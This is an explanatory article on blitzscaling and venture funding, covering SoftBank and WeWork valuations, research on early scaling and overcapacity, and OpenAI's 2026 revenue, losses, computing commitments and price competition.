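### Where the money came from

Amazon went public three years after its founding, having raised about $10 million privately. WeWork filed to go public after nine years, having raised $12 billion, and Uber went public after ten years, having raised $24 billion. A company can postpone an IPO that long only if private investors can supply the capital that the stock market once did.

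SoftBank's Vision Fund, the most extreme example of abundant capital, opened in 2017 with nearly $100 billion, more than all American venture capital firms invested that year. Saudi Arabia was its biggest investor. Outside investors provided around $40 billion of the money on terms that resembled a loan at 7 percent a year.

A fund of that size needs enormous successes. A $100 million fund that owns 20 percent of its companies triples its money if those companies become worth $1.5 billion in total. A $100 billion fund with the same share needs them to become worth $1.5 trillion. The larger fund also has to make large investments, so it looks for companies that can spend billions quickly. WeWork could do that easily by signing more leases.

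Low interest rates helped such funds raise money, because safe bonds paid almost nothing. Low rates also made distant profits more valuable. Suppose investors want 8 percent a year from a risky company when safe bonds pay nothing. They will pay $463 million today for $1 billion due in ten years. If bonds pay 5 percent and investors therefore want 13 percent, they will pay only $295 million, 36 percent less. For $1 billion due in two years, the price falls by 9 percent. Companies that blitzscale expect most of their profits far in the future, so they lose more value when rates rise than companies that expect profits sooner.

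Companies also had reasons to stay private. In 2012 Congress let them have up to 2,000 shareholders, instead of 500, before they had to publish accounts. Founders and staff also no longer needed an IPO to get cash. Half of SoftBank's $2 billion investment in WeWork in January 2019 bought shares from employees and earlier investors, according to CFN's *Confirmed*.

### One success and nine failures

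Venture capital funds earn most of their profit from very few companies. Menlo Ventures invested $20 million in Uber early on and later sold half of its shares for 93 times what it had paid for them. Funds usually last ten years, which leaves a company five or six years to grow before the fund must sell.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies and owns 20 percent of each. Each company can either play it safe and sell for $75 million, or blitzscale, with a one in ten chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion and a nine in ten chance of becoming worth nothing.

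| | All ten play safe | All ten blitzscale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each company | $75 million | $1.5 billion or nothing |
| What the fund receives | $150 million | $300 million on average |
| What a founder with 10 percent receives | $7.5 million | $150 million or nothing |
| Chance that a founder gets nothing | 0 | 90 percent |

If one company succeeds, it returns $300 million, which covers the nine failures and triples the fund's money. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. With thirty companies it would be 4 percent. The pension funds and universities that invest in venture capital also spread their money over many funds.

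A founder has only one company. Suppose she has $200,000 in savings and values every doubling of her wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. The gamble is then worth about as much to her as a guaranteed $190,000, so she should take the $7.5 million. An employee with a few shares and a job to lose has even more reason to avoid the risk.

If the same founder had already sold shares and had $100 million in the bank, the gamble would be the rational choice. Neumann took at least $700 million out of WeWork through share sales and loans before the planned IPO, so he could risk further expansion. Early investors had also sold, including Benchmark, which had led WeWork's first large funding round in 2012. It received about $315 million, some 15 times its investment, though later buyers of WeWork shares lost heavily.

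In this example blitzscaling is also good for the economy, because a one in ten chance of $1.5 billion is worth $150 million on average, twice the safe price. Fund managers may favour it even when it isn't, because they typically take 20 percent of a fund's profits and bear little of its losses. If the chance of success were only 4 percent, the fund would receive $120 million on average, less than the $150 million from playing safe, but the managers' expected share of the profits would rise from $10 million to about $17 million. They will want to raise another fund, so concern for their reputation restrains them to some extent.

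### How a company becomes worth $47 billion

Newspapers calculate a private company's value by multiplying the latest share price by the total number of shares. This works badly when one investor repeatedly sets the price.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and an investor buys 10 million new ones at $10 each. The company is now worth $1.1 billion on paper. A year later the same investor buys another 5 million new shares at $20, which raises the paper value to $2.3 billion. The investor has spent $200 million and holds shares worth $300 million on paper. The $100 million gain comes entirely from the higher price it paid in its own second purchase. If everyone else would pay only $8 a share, the stake is worth $120 million.

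In late 2018 SoftBank was discussing a $16 billion investment in WeWork, but it cut this to $2 billion after technology shares fell and its investors questioned how the Vision Fund was spending their money, according to *SoftBank scaling back WeWork investment* (2019). The smaller deal still valued WeWork at $47 billion.

At the same time, SoftBank was converting earlier rights to buy shares at a price that valued WeWork at only $20 billion, according to the Oman Observer's *SoftBank to invest additional $2bn in WeWork*. Mingtiandi's *SoftBank Said to Cut $16B Investment in WeWork by 88%* put the blended valuation at $36 billion, but most people remembered the highest figure.

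*SoftBank's Big Bet on WeWork Could Turn Sour* (Marinova, 2019) reports that SoftBank held about 29 percent of WeWork after investing $10.65 billion. At a valuation of $47 billion, this stake was worth $13.6 billion, a gain of about $3 billion. At $11 billion, the middle of the range of valuations reported that September, it was worth $3.2 billion, a loss of more than $7 billion.

New investors also often get shares with better terms than everyone else's, so valuing every share at the price they pay overstates what the company is worth. An investor might pay $100 million for a tenth of a company, with a right to be repaid before other shareholders. This gives the company a headline value of $1 billion, but if it later sells for $100 million, the new investor recovers the full investment and the other shareholders get nothing.

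Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, read the legal filings of 135 American private companies with reported values above $1 billion and estimated what each type of share was worth. Reported values were on average 48 percent too high. Once Gornall and Strebulaev allowed for the special terms attached to some shares, 65 of the companies fell below $1 billion. Ordinary shares, the kind employees usually hold, were overvalued by 56 percent.

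These estimates depend on a model, because the shares rarely trade. They also can't account for most of WeWork's fall. Correcting the $47 billion valuation for an average overstatement would give about $32 billion, almost three times what the stock market seemed willing to pay. The rest of the gap came mostly from disagreement about the business.

### After interest rates rose

The US Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero until March 2022 and raised it above 5 percent by mid-2023. Worldwide venture funding fell from roughly $680 billion in 2021 to under $300 billion in 2023. SoftBank's Vision Funds lost about $27 billion in the year to March 2022 and $32 billion the year after.

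Unprofitable companies had to accept worse terms from investors or stop relying on outside money. A 2021 funding round led by SoftBank valued Klarna, a Swedish payments company, at $45.6 billion. A year later Klarna raised money at a valuation of $6.7 billion, and in 2025 it went public at about $15 billion. The valuation of Getir, a Turkish start-up that delivered groceries within minutes, fell from almost $12 billion in 2022 to $2.5 billion in 2023, and the company left the United States and western Europe the following year. Wansley and Weinstein cite a report that some companies in this business were losing more than $20 an order.

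Uber adapted more successfully. In May 2022 Khosrowshahi told employees that investors now cared about free cash flow, and Uber cut its marketing and slowed its hiring. The subsidies had at least built a business that could survive without them, and Uber made its first quarterly operating profit a year later.

Higher interest rates were only part of the cause. Demand for home delivery fell as the pandemic eased, and WeWork had been in trouble since 2019, when rates were still low. High rates also do not always stop investors, who put record sums into AI companies in 2025 even though rates were still far above their 2021 level.

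### The case for patient investors

Wansley and Weinstein are very critical of WeWork, but they think it is a mistake to conclude that its backers must have been irrational. A small chance of owning part of the next Google can be worth a large bet, and a bad outcome does not prove that the odds were bad. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had some reason to trust his own judgement, because his company's initial $20 million investment in Alibaba in 2000 had led to a stake worth more than $50 billion by 2014.

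Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, is better evidence than WeWork for patience with losses. SoftBank and the Vision Fund invested $3 billion in it between 2015 and 2018 while it built its own warehouses and delivery network. Coupang went public in 2021, when SoftBank's stake was worth many times its purchase price, and made its first annual operating profit in 2023. Warehouses and delivery routes cost less per parcel as orders increase, so the early losses made lower costs possible later. SoftBank was just as patient with WeWork, but adding buildings did not lower WeWork's rent on the others.

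It is less clear that such companies need private money. Public shareholders and bondholders tolerated years of losses at Amazon and years of negative cash flow at Netflix. More than three-quarters of the companies that went public in 2017 had lost money in the previous year. Stock market investors turned WeWork down about five weeks after they first saw its accounts. Refusing was harder for SoftBank, because a lower price for new shares would also have reduced the value of the billions it had already invested.

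## What a large study of startups found about scaling early

Case histories like those of Uber and WeWork show how blitzscaling can succeed or fail, but not how often it does either. This is the weakness behind O'Reilly's charge of survivorship bias. Suppose 900 startups scale early and 9 become famous, while 100 wait and 2 become famous. Nine of the eleven famous companies scaled early, so scaling early looks like the better strategy, even though the startups that waited were twice as likely to become famous.

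Hoffman and Yeh reply in Quartz that they never told all entrepreneurs to blitzscale. They praise the French Laundry, a restaurant Thomas Keller launched the year Bezos founded Amazon, which still served only 60 customers a day. They also accept that any one blitzscaling company will probably fail. But they compare Amazon, worth about $800 billion, with five companies that O'Reilly admires for growing without blitzscaling, including Mailchimp and Atlassian, which were together worth about $30 billion. That comparison leaves out every blitzscaler that went bankrupt, and O'Reilly's five are survivors too, so settling the argument requires a sample that includes companies that failed.

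### Job postings from 38,000 startups

In *When do startups scale?* (2024), Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School analysed 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. Their data also covered venture funding, patents, closures, acquisitions and IPOs.

Lee and Kim distinguish experimentation, when a startup tests and changes its idea, from scaling, when it commits money and staff to one idea and tries to win more customers. Companies do not announce when they start to scale, so Lee and Kim dated the change from a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or a salesperson, roles that startups typically fill when they begin to scale.

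The average startup began scaling after four years. Those that began within 6 to 12 months of their founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail than those that scaled later, according to Wharton's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton. The increase is relative, so if 30 of every 100 later scalers failed, 36 to 42 of every 100 early scalers would.

A venture capital fund can accept more failures if it also gets more large successes. But Lee and Kim found no evidence that startups that scaled early were more likely to go public or be acquired.

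That result concerns the chance of a sale or IPO, not how much the company is worth. If 50 of 1,000 startups sell for $100 million each, their owners receive $5 billion. If 49 sell for $20 million each and one becomes worth $20 billion, the total is about $21 billion from the same number of successes. The oldest companies in the sample were also about thirteen years old when the study appeared, and Uber took ten years to go public. The study is therefore much better evidence about ordinary startups than about the rare giants that Hoffman and Yeh's case depends on.

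The link between early scaling and failure was especially strong among platform companies, which connect groups of users, as Airbnb and Uber do. This surprised Lee and Kim, because platforms have the network effects that are supposed to make blitzscaling worthwhile. Hoffman and Yeh could answer that most companies fail in any winner-take-most market. But early scalers should still win more often than companies that waited, and Lee and Kim found no such benefit in the sample as a whole.

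### Why scaling early might do harm

Lee and Kim conclude that for most startups, the risk of scaling early and committing to an idea that does not work is greater than the risk of waiting and having a competitor copy the idea.

Early scalers in the sample did less A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of customers and compares the results. A startup unsure whether to charge $10 or $15 a month can test both prices within weeks. Once it has hired twenty salespeople and signed contracts at $10, changing the price is much harder.

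Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that a startup he ran as a student failed in this way after its investors urged him to outpace his competitors. He prefers the example of PillPack, an online pharmacy founded in 2013, which experimented for several years before it began scaling in 2016 and sold itself to Amazon in 2018. PillPack is also a hand-picked success, so it shows only that a company can wait three years to scale and still do well.

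Lee and Kim found an association between early scaling and failure, but they could not test whether one causes the other by randomly assigning startups to grow quickly or slowly. Startups in established markets tended to scale earlier than those that entered a market without competitors, according to the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study. If established markets are also harder to survive in, some early scalers may have failed because of where they competed. Investors may also affect the result. Norback, Persson and Tag (2025), in *Risky Business*, treat the pace of scaling as the venture capital firm's decision, and such firms may push hardest for growth in the riskiest businesses.

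The figures could also understate the harm from scaling early, because a startup with an unusually good product may find customers sooner and therefore scale sooner.

A startup that begins to scale in its fourth year has already survived for three. A study that counted failures from the date of founding would therefore make late scaling look safer even if timing had no effect on the risk of failure. The accuracy of the 20 to 40 percent figure depends on how well the study corrected for this.

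### Is this a test of blitzscaling?

Lee and Kim advise startups to hire and expand once they are confident of product-market fit. This is close to the advice they criticise, since Hoffman and Yeh also want startups to find product-market fit first.

The study also measures how old a startup was when it began to scale, not how fast it then grew or how much it lost. A company that hired one salesperson in its eighth month and soon made a profit counts as an early scaler. A company that experimented for four years and then lost $1 billion in one year counts as a late one, even though only the second company blitzscaled. Airbnb's founders had been working on their business for about three years when Wimdu appeared.

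The results still bear on Hoffman and Yeh's advice, because founders have to judge whether they have product-market fit. Many of the early scalers presumably believed they had it. Lee says early demand excites founders and helps them raise money, which they spend on sales staff before they know whether the demand will last. If founders often misjudge this, a rule to blitzscale only after finding product-market fit will fail even if it is right in principle.

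*Measure Twice, Cut Once*, a study in the journal Organization Science, looks more closely at how companies make that judgement. It compares three pairs of promising young firms. *Startups Best Off Building Business, Not Chasing Buzz*, from the University of Washington's Foster School, reports that all six sold fashion online and had plenty of funding. The successful firms worked first on making money on each sale, and deliberately delayed growth until they did. Six companies are too few to show how often this works, but the study followed them for about a decade, so it could trace the order of their decisions, which job postings can't show.

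### Figures that favour speed

The best-known numbers on the other side come from *Grow fast or die slow*, a study by the consulting firm McKinsey of about 3,000 software and online companies from 1980 to 2012. Companies growing by more than 60 percent when they reached $100 million in revenue were eight times as likely to reach $1 billion as those growing by less than 20 percent. High-growth companies also returned five times as much to shareholders as medium-growth ones.

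Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a company growing 60 percent a year goes from $100 million to $1 billion in revenue in about five years, while one growing 20 percent a year needs almost thirteen. Most companies with $100 million in revenue have also already found product-market fit, and only 28 percent of the companies in McKinsey's database reached that level. A startup could therefore follow both studies by experimenting patiently until its product works and then growing fast.

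The McKinsey figures do not show that overspending caused the growth. The faster-growing companies may have had better products, and McKinsey found no correlation between a company's cost structure and its growth rate.

David Kirsch of the University of Maryland's Smith School found that nearly half of the internet startups of the 1990s survived at least five years. That survival rate was as good as or better than that of other new industries, although people often remember the dot-com crash as a near-total collapse. Kirsch also found that the "Get Big Fast" strategy many of the startups followed was unsuccessful and may have helped cause some of the failures.

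### When capacity overshoots demand

A company can have a popular product, gain a cost advantage from its size and still lose money by growing too fast. *Getting Big Too Fast* (Sterman, Henderson and colleagues, 2007) shows this with a simulation of two companies selling a new product such as a camcorder.

In the model, the cost per unit falls 30 percent each time a company doubles the total number of units it has made. After three doublings, a unit costs about 34 percent of what it did at the start (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The company that sells more can therefore charge less, which brings it still more customers.

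Demand spreads partly by word of mouth, so sales climb quickly, peak as new buyers run out, and then fall to the level of replacement purchases.

Companies need a year on average to add or remove capacity, so they must forecast sales a year ahead. They assume that recent growth will continue. With current sales D, recent growth rate g and a delay of λ years, the forecast is D × e^(gλ).

For example, customers bought 5 million units last year and 10 million this year, so an aggressive company and its cautious rival both forecast 20 million next year. The aggressive company wants 80 percent of the market, so it builds capacity for 16 million units, and its rival builds for the other 4 million. But demand is levelling off, and customers buy only 12 million. If each company keeps its share, the aggressive one sells 9.6 million and has idle capacity for 6.4 million, four times as much as its rival.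 The idle capacity is expensive because fixed costs in the model start out three times as high as variable costs.

The table shows each company's total profit over forty years in billions of dollars, discounted to its present value.

| Time to adjust capacity | Sales peak | Both aggressive | Aggressive company against cautious rival | Both cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About year 20 | 3.2 each | 5.1 against 2.1 | 3.8 each |
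| None | About year 6 | 6.5 each | 9.4 against 4.8 | 7.6 each |
| One year | About year 20 | −7.0 each | 4.8 against 0.9 | 3.5 each |
| One year | About year 6 | −19.7 each | −1.7 against 0.2 | 1.9 each |

If capacity adjusts instantly, each company earns more by being aggressive whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both held back. This is the usual argument for getting big fast. If capacity takes a year to adjust and the market grows slowly, being aggressive earns more only against a cautious rival. Sterman and colleagues call this case a prisoner's dilemma too, but in their figures a company facing an aggressive rival earns $0.9 billion by being cautious and loses $7 billion by being aggressive.

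In the fast market with a delay, caution is the better choice against either kind of rival. The aggressive company still gets the advantage it sought, with costs 57 percent below its rival's, but it loses $1.7 billion because it never earns back the cost of its idle capacity. Speed therefore does the most damage in a fast-growing market, even though such a market seems to call for it.

The paper's real-world example is JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic equipment with few serious competitors. It expanded rapidly in the late 1990s and did not expect demand to collapse. It cut more than 23,000 jobs, 81 percent of its workforce, and lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003. Most of the loss came from writing down the value of companies it had bought at boom prices. Overcapacity explains only a small part, since the company's sales never reached $1 billion in a quarter.

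Some of the model's assumptions hurt the aggressive company. For example, it cannot use idle factories for a new product, and the pool of possible customers never grows. Other assumptions help it, since neither company can go bankrupt and each knows the other's plans almost at once. Better forecasting would also help the aggressive company, but participants in an earlier experiment by Paich and Sterman consistently failed to foresee the sales peak of a simulated product, even after a lot of practice.

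The lesson applies most to companies that cannot shed capacity quickly, such as WeWork with its 15-year leases or Amazon with the warehouses it built in 1999. It matters less for a company such as Airbnb, whose hosts supply the rooms.

### What very fast growth does to employees

The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that a firm can grow only as fast as it can absorb new managers, who need time to gain experience with the firm and each other. If it expands faster, it becomes less efficient.

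Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025), in *Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce*, combined startups' financial data with employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. Job satisfaction rose with workforce growth up to a point and then fell. It peaked at about 138 percent growth a year, according to Syracuse University's Whitman School, in *The Hidden Cost of Startup Growth* (2025).

A startup that grows by 138 percent in a year goes from 100 employees to 238, so more than half of its staff are new. Amazon's workforce grew by 262 percent in 1999, so at least 72 percent of its employees at the end of the year had been there for less than twelve months.

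Reviews of startups that hired very quickly showed problems with trust, inclusion and cohesion. Sales growth had no direct effect on satisfaction, but very fast sales growth exposed weaknesses in management. Bort and colleagues call the support for their curve modest and find serious management problems only at the most extreme rates of growth. Employees choose whether to post a review, so the reviewers may not be typical.

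A larger Swedish study, *Growing pains in scale-ups* by Genedy, Hellerstedt and colleagues, covered 10,908 employees of new companies and found that scaling was associated with more burnout and lower job satisfaction. Johan Wiklund, who worked on both studies, told the Whitman School that not everyone with a stake in a company benefits equally when it scales, and that moderate growth can be a deliberate choice.

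## OpenAI: free access, heavy losses and advance orders for computing

OpenAI had strong evidence of demand before it began its heaviest spending. It released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022 and reached $1 billion of revenue within a year, according to OpenAI (2026). Lee and Kim's main worry, that a startup will expand before it knows whether customers want its product, therefore hardly applies. But OpenAI does not yet know whether customers will pay enough to cover the research that keeps its models competitive. By Hoffman and Yeh's definition, that uncertainty makes its growth blitzscaling rather than fastscaling.

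### How a free service brings in money

Anyone can use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI earns revenue from subscribers, advertisers, companies that buy the service for their staff, and software developers. The developers build OpenAI's models into their own products through a connection called an API and pay based on usage.

OpenAI expects free use of ChatGPT to lead to paid use. People who get used to it at home want it at work, so the free service does some of the work of sales staff at other software companies. Business customers provided more than 40 percent of revenue in March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they provided over half by November, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

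At the start of December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI gave the subscriber figure at a press briefing reported by Business Insider. In February it had announced 50 million subscribers, excluding business plans. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) counted another 9 million paying business users that month, so the like-for-like increase is probably closer to 70 percent than 100 percent.

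OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a last resort (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). By early December they were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (*OpenAI被困在增长里*, 2026). That is about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and less than $3 a year for each non-paying user. Even this rate overstates typical sales, because OpenAI calculated it from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year.

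When someone on the $20-a-month plan starts using ChatGPT twice as much, OpenAI's costs rise but its revenue from that subscriber doesn't. Developers pay by use, so revenue from them rises along with costs.

### Answering users and training models

Chips in a data centre run the model again for each request, a process called inference. A long answer costs more than a short one, and an agent that works through a task in many steps costs far more than a chat. OpenAI's direct costs therefore rise as more people use its products, unlike those of an ordinary software company.

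To train a model, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. A training run costs the same whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion, so spending on training resembles Netflix's spending on programmes more than Uber's spending on rides.

Unlike Netflix, OpenAI counts its research spending as an expense straight away, which makes its losses look larger while that spending is growing. Spreading the cost would not reduce those losses much if each model is out of date within a year.

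Research also involves staff, experiments and a growing amount of inference from researchers using OpenAI's models in their own work. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay, 62 percent more than in September, according to Huxiu.

### The first quarter of 2026

The best breakdown of these costs comes from documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. The Information, a technology news site, first reported them on 16 June 2026, and *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) summarises its report. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter. It spent $3.5 billion on direct costs, mostly inference, and $8.6 billion on research, including training. Its operating loss was $9.3 billion, which implies about $2.9 billion of other costs, such as marketing and administration.

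The table shows what would happen if revenue grew while gross margin and all other costs stayed the same. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Actual | Revenue doubles | Revenue quadruples | Revenue reaches $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 11.4 | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| Direct costs | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 18.4 |
| Left after direct costs | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| Left after research (8.6) | −6.4 | −4.2 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
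| Left after other costs (2.9) | −9.3 | −7.1 | −2.7 | +0.1 |

If its revenue doubled, OpenAI would have $4.4 billion to pay for $8.6 billion of research. Its revenue would have to be almost four times as high to cover research and more than five times as high to break even.

OpenAI's gross margin had risen from 33 to 39 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). But even with a 70 percent margin, doubled revenue would produce a gross profit of $8.0 billion, less than the company spent on research. Without any research spending, OpenAI would still have made a loss, because its other costs exceeded its gross profit by $0.7 billion.

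OpenAI's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $21.3 billion, but $12.4 billion of it came from revaluing rights that investors hold, which used no cash. Its cash burn was only $3.7 billion (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, Reuters). Share-based pay of $2.3 billion explains part of the gap between the operating loss and the cash burn. The rest probably reflects OpenAI's unpaid bills and the interest earned on its savings.

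### Losses and revenue up to December

OpenAI's revenue and losses have both grown quickly since then. The third-quarter figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in November. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* (2026) gives the first-quarter ratio, again from The Information. The loss figures exclude share-based pay, and the second-quarter revenue is calculated from the reported loss and margin.

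| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss before share-based pay | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $1.22 |
| Second | about $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The three losses add up to $28 billion, not far short of Uber's operating losses over nine years.

The third quarter is a fair test of the earlier calculation, because revenue was 75 percent higher than in the first. The operating loss, including share-based pay, was $13.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, attributes this figure to the Financial Times. Between the first and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by $4.3 billion and its costs by $8.5 billion. The table above was too favourable to the company because it assumed that research and other costs would not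 rise.

On 1 December The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) was the first to report that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. In February the company had forecast $25 billion, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), which attributes the increase to computing contracts and the cost of developing hardware, including a chip of OpenAI's own design. The company burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it must expect to burn about $41 billion in the other three.

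At the same time, OpenAI has cut its forecast of the cash it will burn in 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion. Its forecast for 2026 and 2027 together has therefore risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so on these forecasts the company has mainly brought its spending forward. The new forecast for 2027, however, assumes that revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

Recent sales make that look ambitious. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue extended over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The figure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection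 of how much its other customers will use, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Press accounts disagree about how badly OpenAI missed its targets. Landymore reports that investors had heard a figure of $70 billion a month before the $50 billion announced in October. 虎嗅 describes the $70 billion as a target for the end of the year. This fits later reports of a 20 percent shortfall better, because a shortfall of that size implies a November target of about $62 billion, on the way to $70 billion.

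If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its present rate throughout 2027, the company would take in $50 billion instead of $105 billion. At a gross margin of 39 percent, that would reduce gross profit by about $21 billion and raise the year's cash burn from $40 billion to around $61 billion. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about two such years. The calculation assumes that the cost of serving customers would fall along with sales, which OpenAI's contracts may prevent.

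### Orders for computing up to 2030

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing from cloud providers by 2030, according to shareholder documents that The Information reported in June. That averages $133 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's expected revenue in 2026. Most of the $665 billion is not on its balance sheet, because a company usually records a debt for a service only once the supplier has provided it.

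Other published totals measure slightly different things. In February OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) covered the first increase. A company presentation from the same month put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Part of the increase from $750 billion to $856 billion may come from a broader definition.

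AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts only signed contracts and puts OpenAI's total at $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.

OpenAI can pay these bills only if its revenue grows extremely fast. The July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If revenue is $35 billion this year and $105 billion next year, then grows at a constant rate to that figure, it will total about $880 billion over the five years, only slightly more than the planned spending on computing and infrastructure.

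Uber could cut a subsidy within days by changing its app, and it stopped losing money in China by selling the business. An AI company has to order computing capacity years ahead, because its suppliers need time to find sites, power and chips. A company that expects $100 billion of sales might order $50 billion of computing to serve them. If sales reach only $60 billion, it needs $30 billion of computing but still owes $50 billion. A ride-hailing company that spends 50 cents on subsidies for every dollar of fares would spend only $30 billion after the same fall in sales.

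This is the overcapacity problem in Sterman and colleagues' simulation, and WeWork had the same problem with its leases. OpenAI can at least use spare computing for research, whereas WeWork earned nothing from empty offices.

OpenAI may not have to pay the full face value of its commitments. AIStockWire's total includes contracts that set only a maximum, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. A supplier might also accept a smaller contract if the alternative were OpenAI's bankruptcy. But Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI with borrowed money, so it cannot easily forgive the payments.

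OpenAI's cash burn also leaves out what its partners spend. Suppose a data centre costs $40 billion to build. If OpenAI built it, the full $40 billion would count as cash burn before the centre opened. If a supplier built it and charged $6 billion a year in rent, OpenAI would burn $6 billion in the first year and owe the rest of the rent in later years. This is how its forecast cash burn for 2026 to 2030 could fall from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July while its planned spending on computing rose.

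### Suppliers that are also investors

In March 2026 OpenAI completed a funding round of $122 billion that valued it at $852 billion. The round was about five times what Uber raised from private investors in ten years, and larger than SoftBank's Vision Fund. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, together making up 90 percent of the round. But $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

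Uber and WeWork raised most of their money from investors who would profit only if the shares rose in value. Some of OpenAI's investors, including Amazon and Nvidia, also sell it computing and chips. Deutscher (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, that an energy company owned by SoftBank is leasing OpenAI a 10-gigawatt data centre campus. Microsoft, a long-standing investor, holds one of the largest contracts to supply OpenAI.

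Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $30 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $10 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $30 billion of sales and $20 billion of profit, but it has only got its own $30 billion back. After the cost of making the chips, it has $10 billion less cash than it started with, plus shares in the AI company. This is a good deal if the shares hold their value, but if they become worthless, the chipmaker has in effect given away the chips and lost $10 billion.

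The arrangement also has ordinary advantages. A supplier knows its customer's business well, and it can accept a lower return on the shares because it earns a margin on the sales. Nvidia has been more cautious than its early announcements implied. It signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion but took only the $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

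Nvidia has since taken on a different risk by guaranteeing up to $105 billion of credit for a data centre project in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing, 虎嗅 reports. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, so financially stronger companies borrow or give guarantees on its behalf.

OpenAI found it harder to raise money during the autumn. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors were interested, so it cut the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion, and it was still trying to complete the round in early December. Its rival Anthropic went public in November, which gave investors another way to put money into AI and a set of accounts to compare with OpenAI's.

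OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and a source told Reuters that month that it could take place as early as September. The company now plans to go public in 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves quickly.

### Price cuts and the value of a lead

OpenAI's investors are counting on a lasting lead, but competitors have matched its recent models within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and cost 40 percent as much per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 at 40 percent of the price. In October, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of what OpenAI charged developers for GPT-6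 Astra.

OpenAI, too, has lowered the price of its latest model to win more business customers, according to 金融界. The Decoder had described a price war with Anthropic and Chinese developers when the first-quarter figures came out.

As with Amazon's cloud services, lower prices may partly reflect lower costs, since better chips and software make each answer cheaper to produce. Suppose OpenAI charges $10 for a job that costs it $6.10, a gross margin of 39 percent. If it cuts the price to $6 and its costs stay the same, it loses 10 cents on each job. If its costs also fall by 40 percent, it keeps its margin but earns $2.34 a job instead of $3.90, so it must sell two thirds more jobs to earn the same gross profit. Whether selling AI below cost could be unlawful depends on how competition law treats recoupment.

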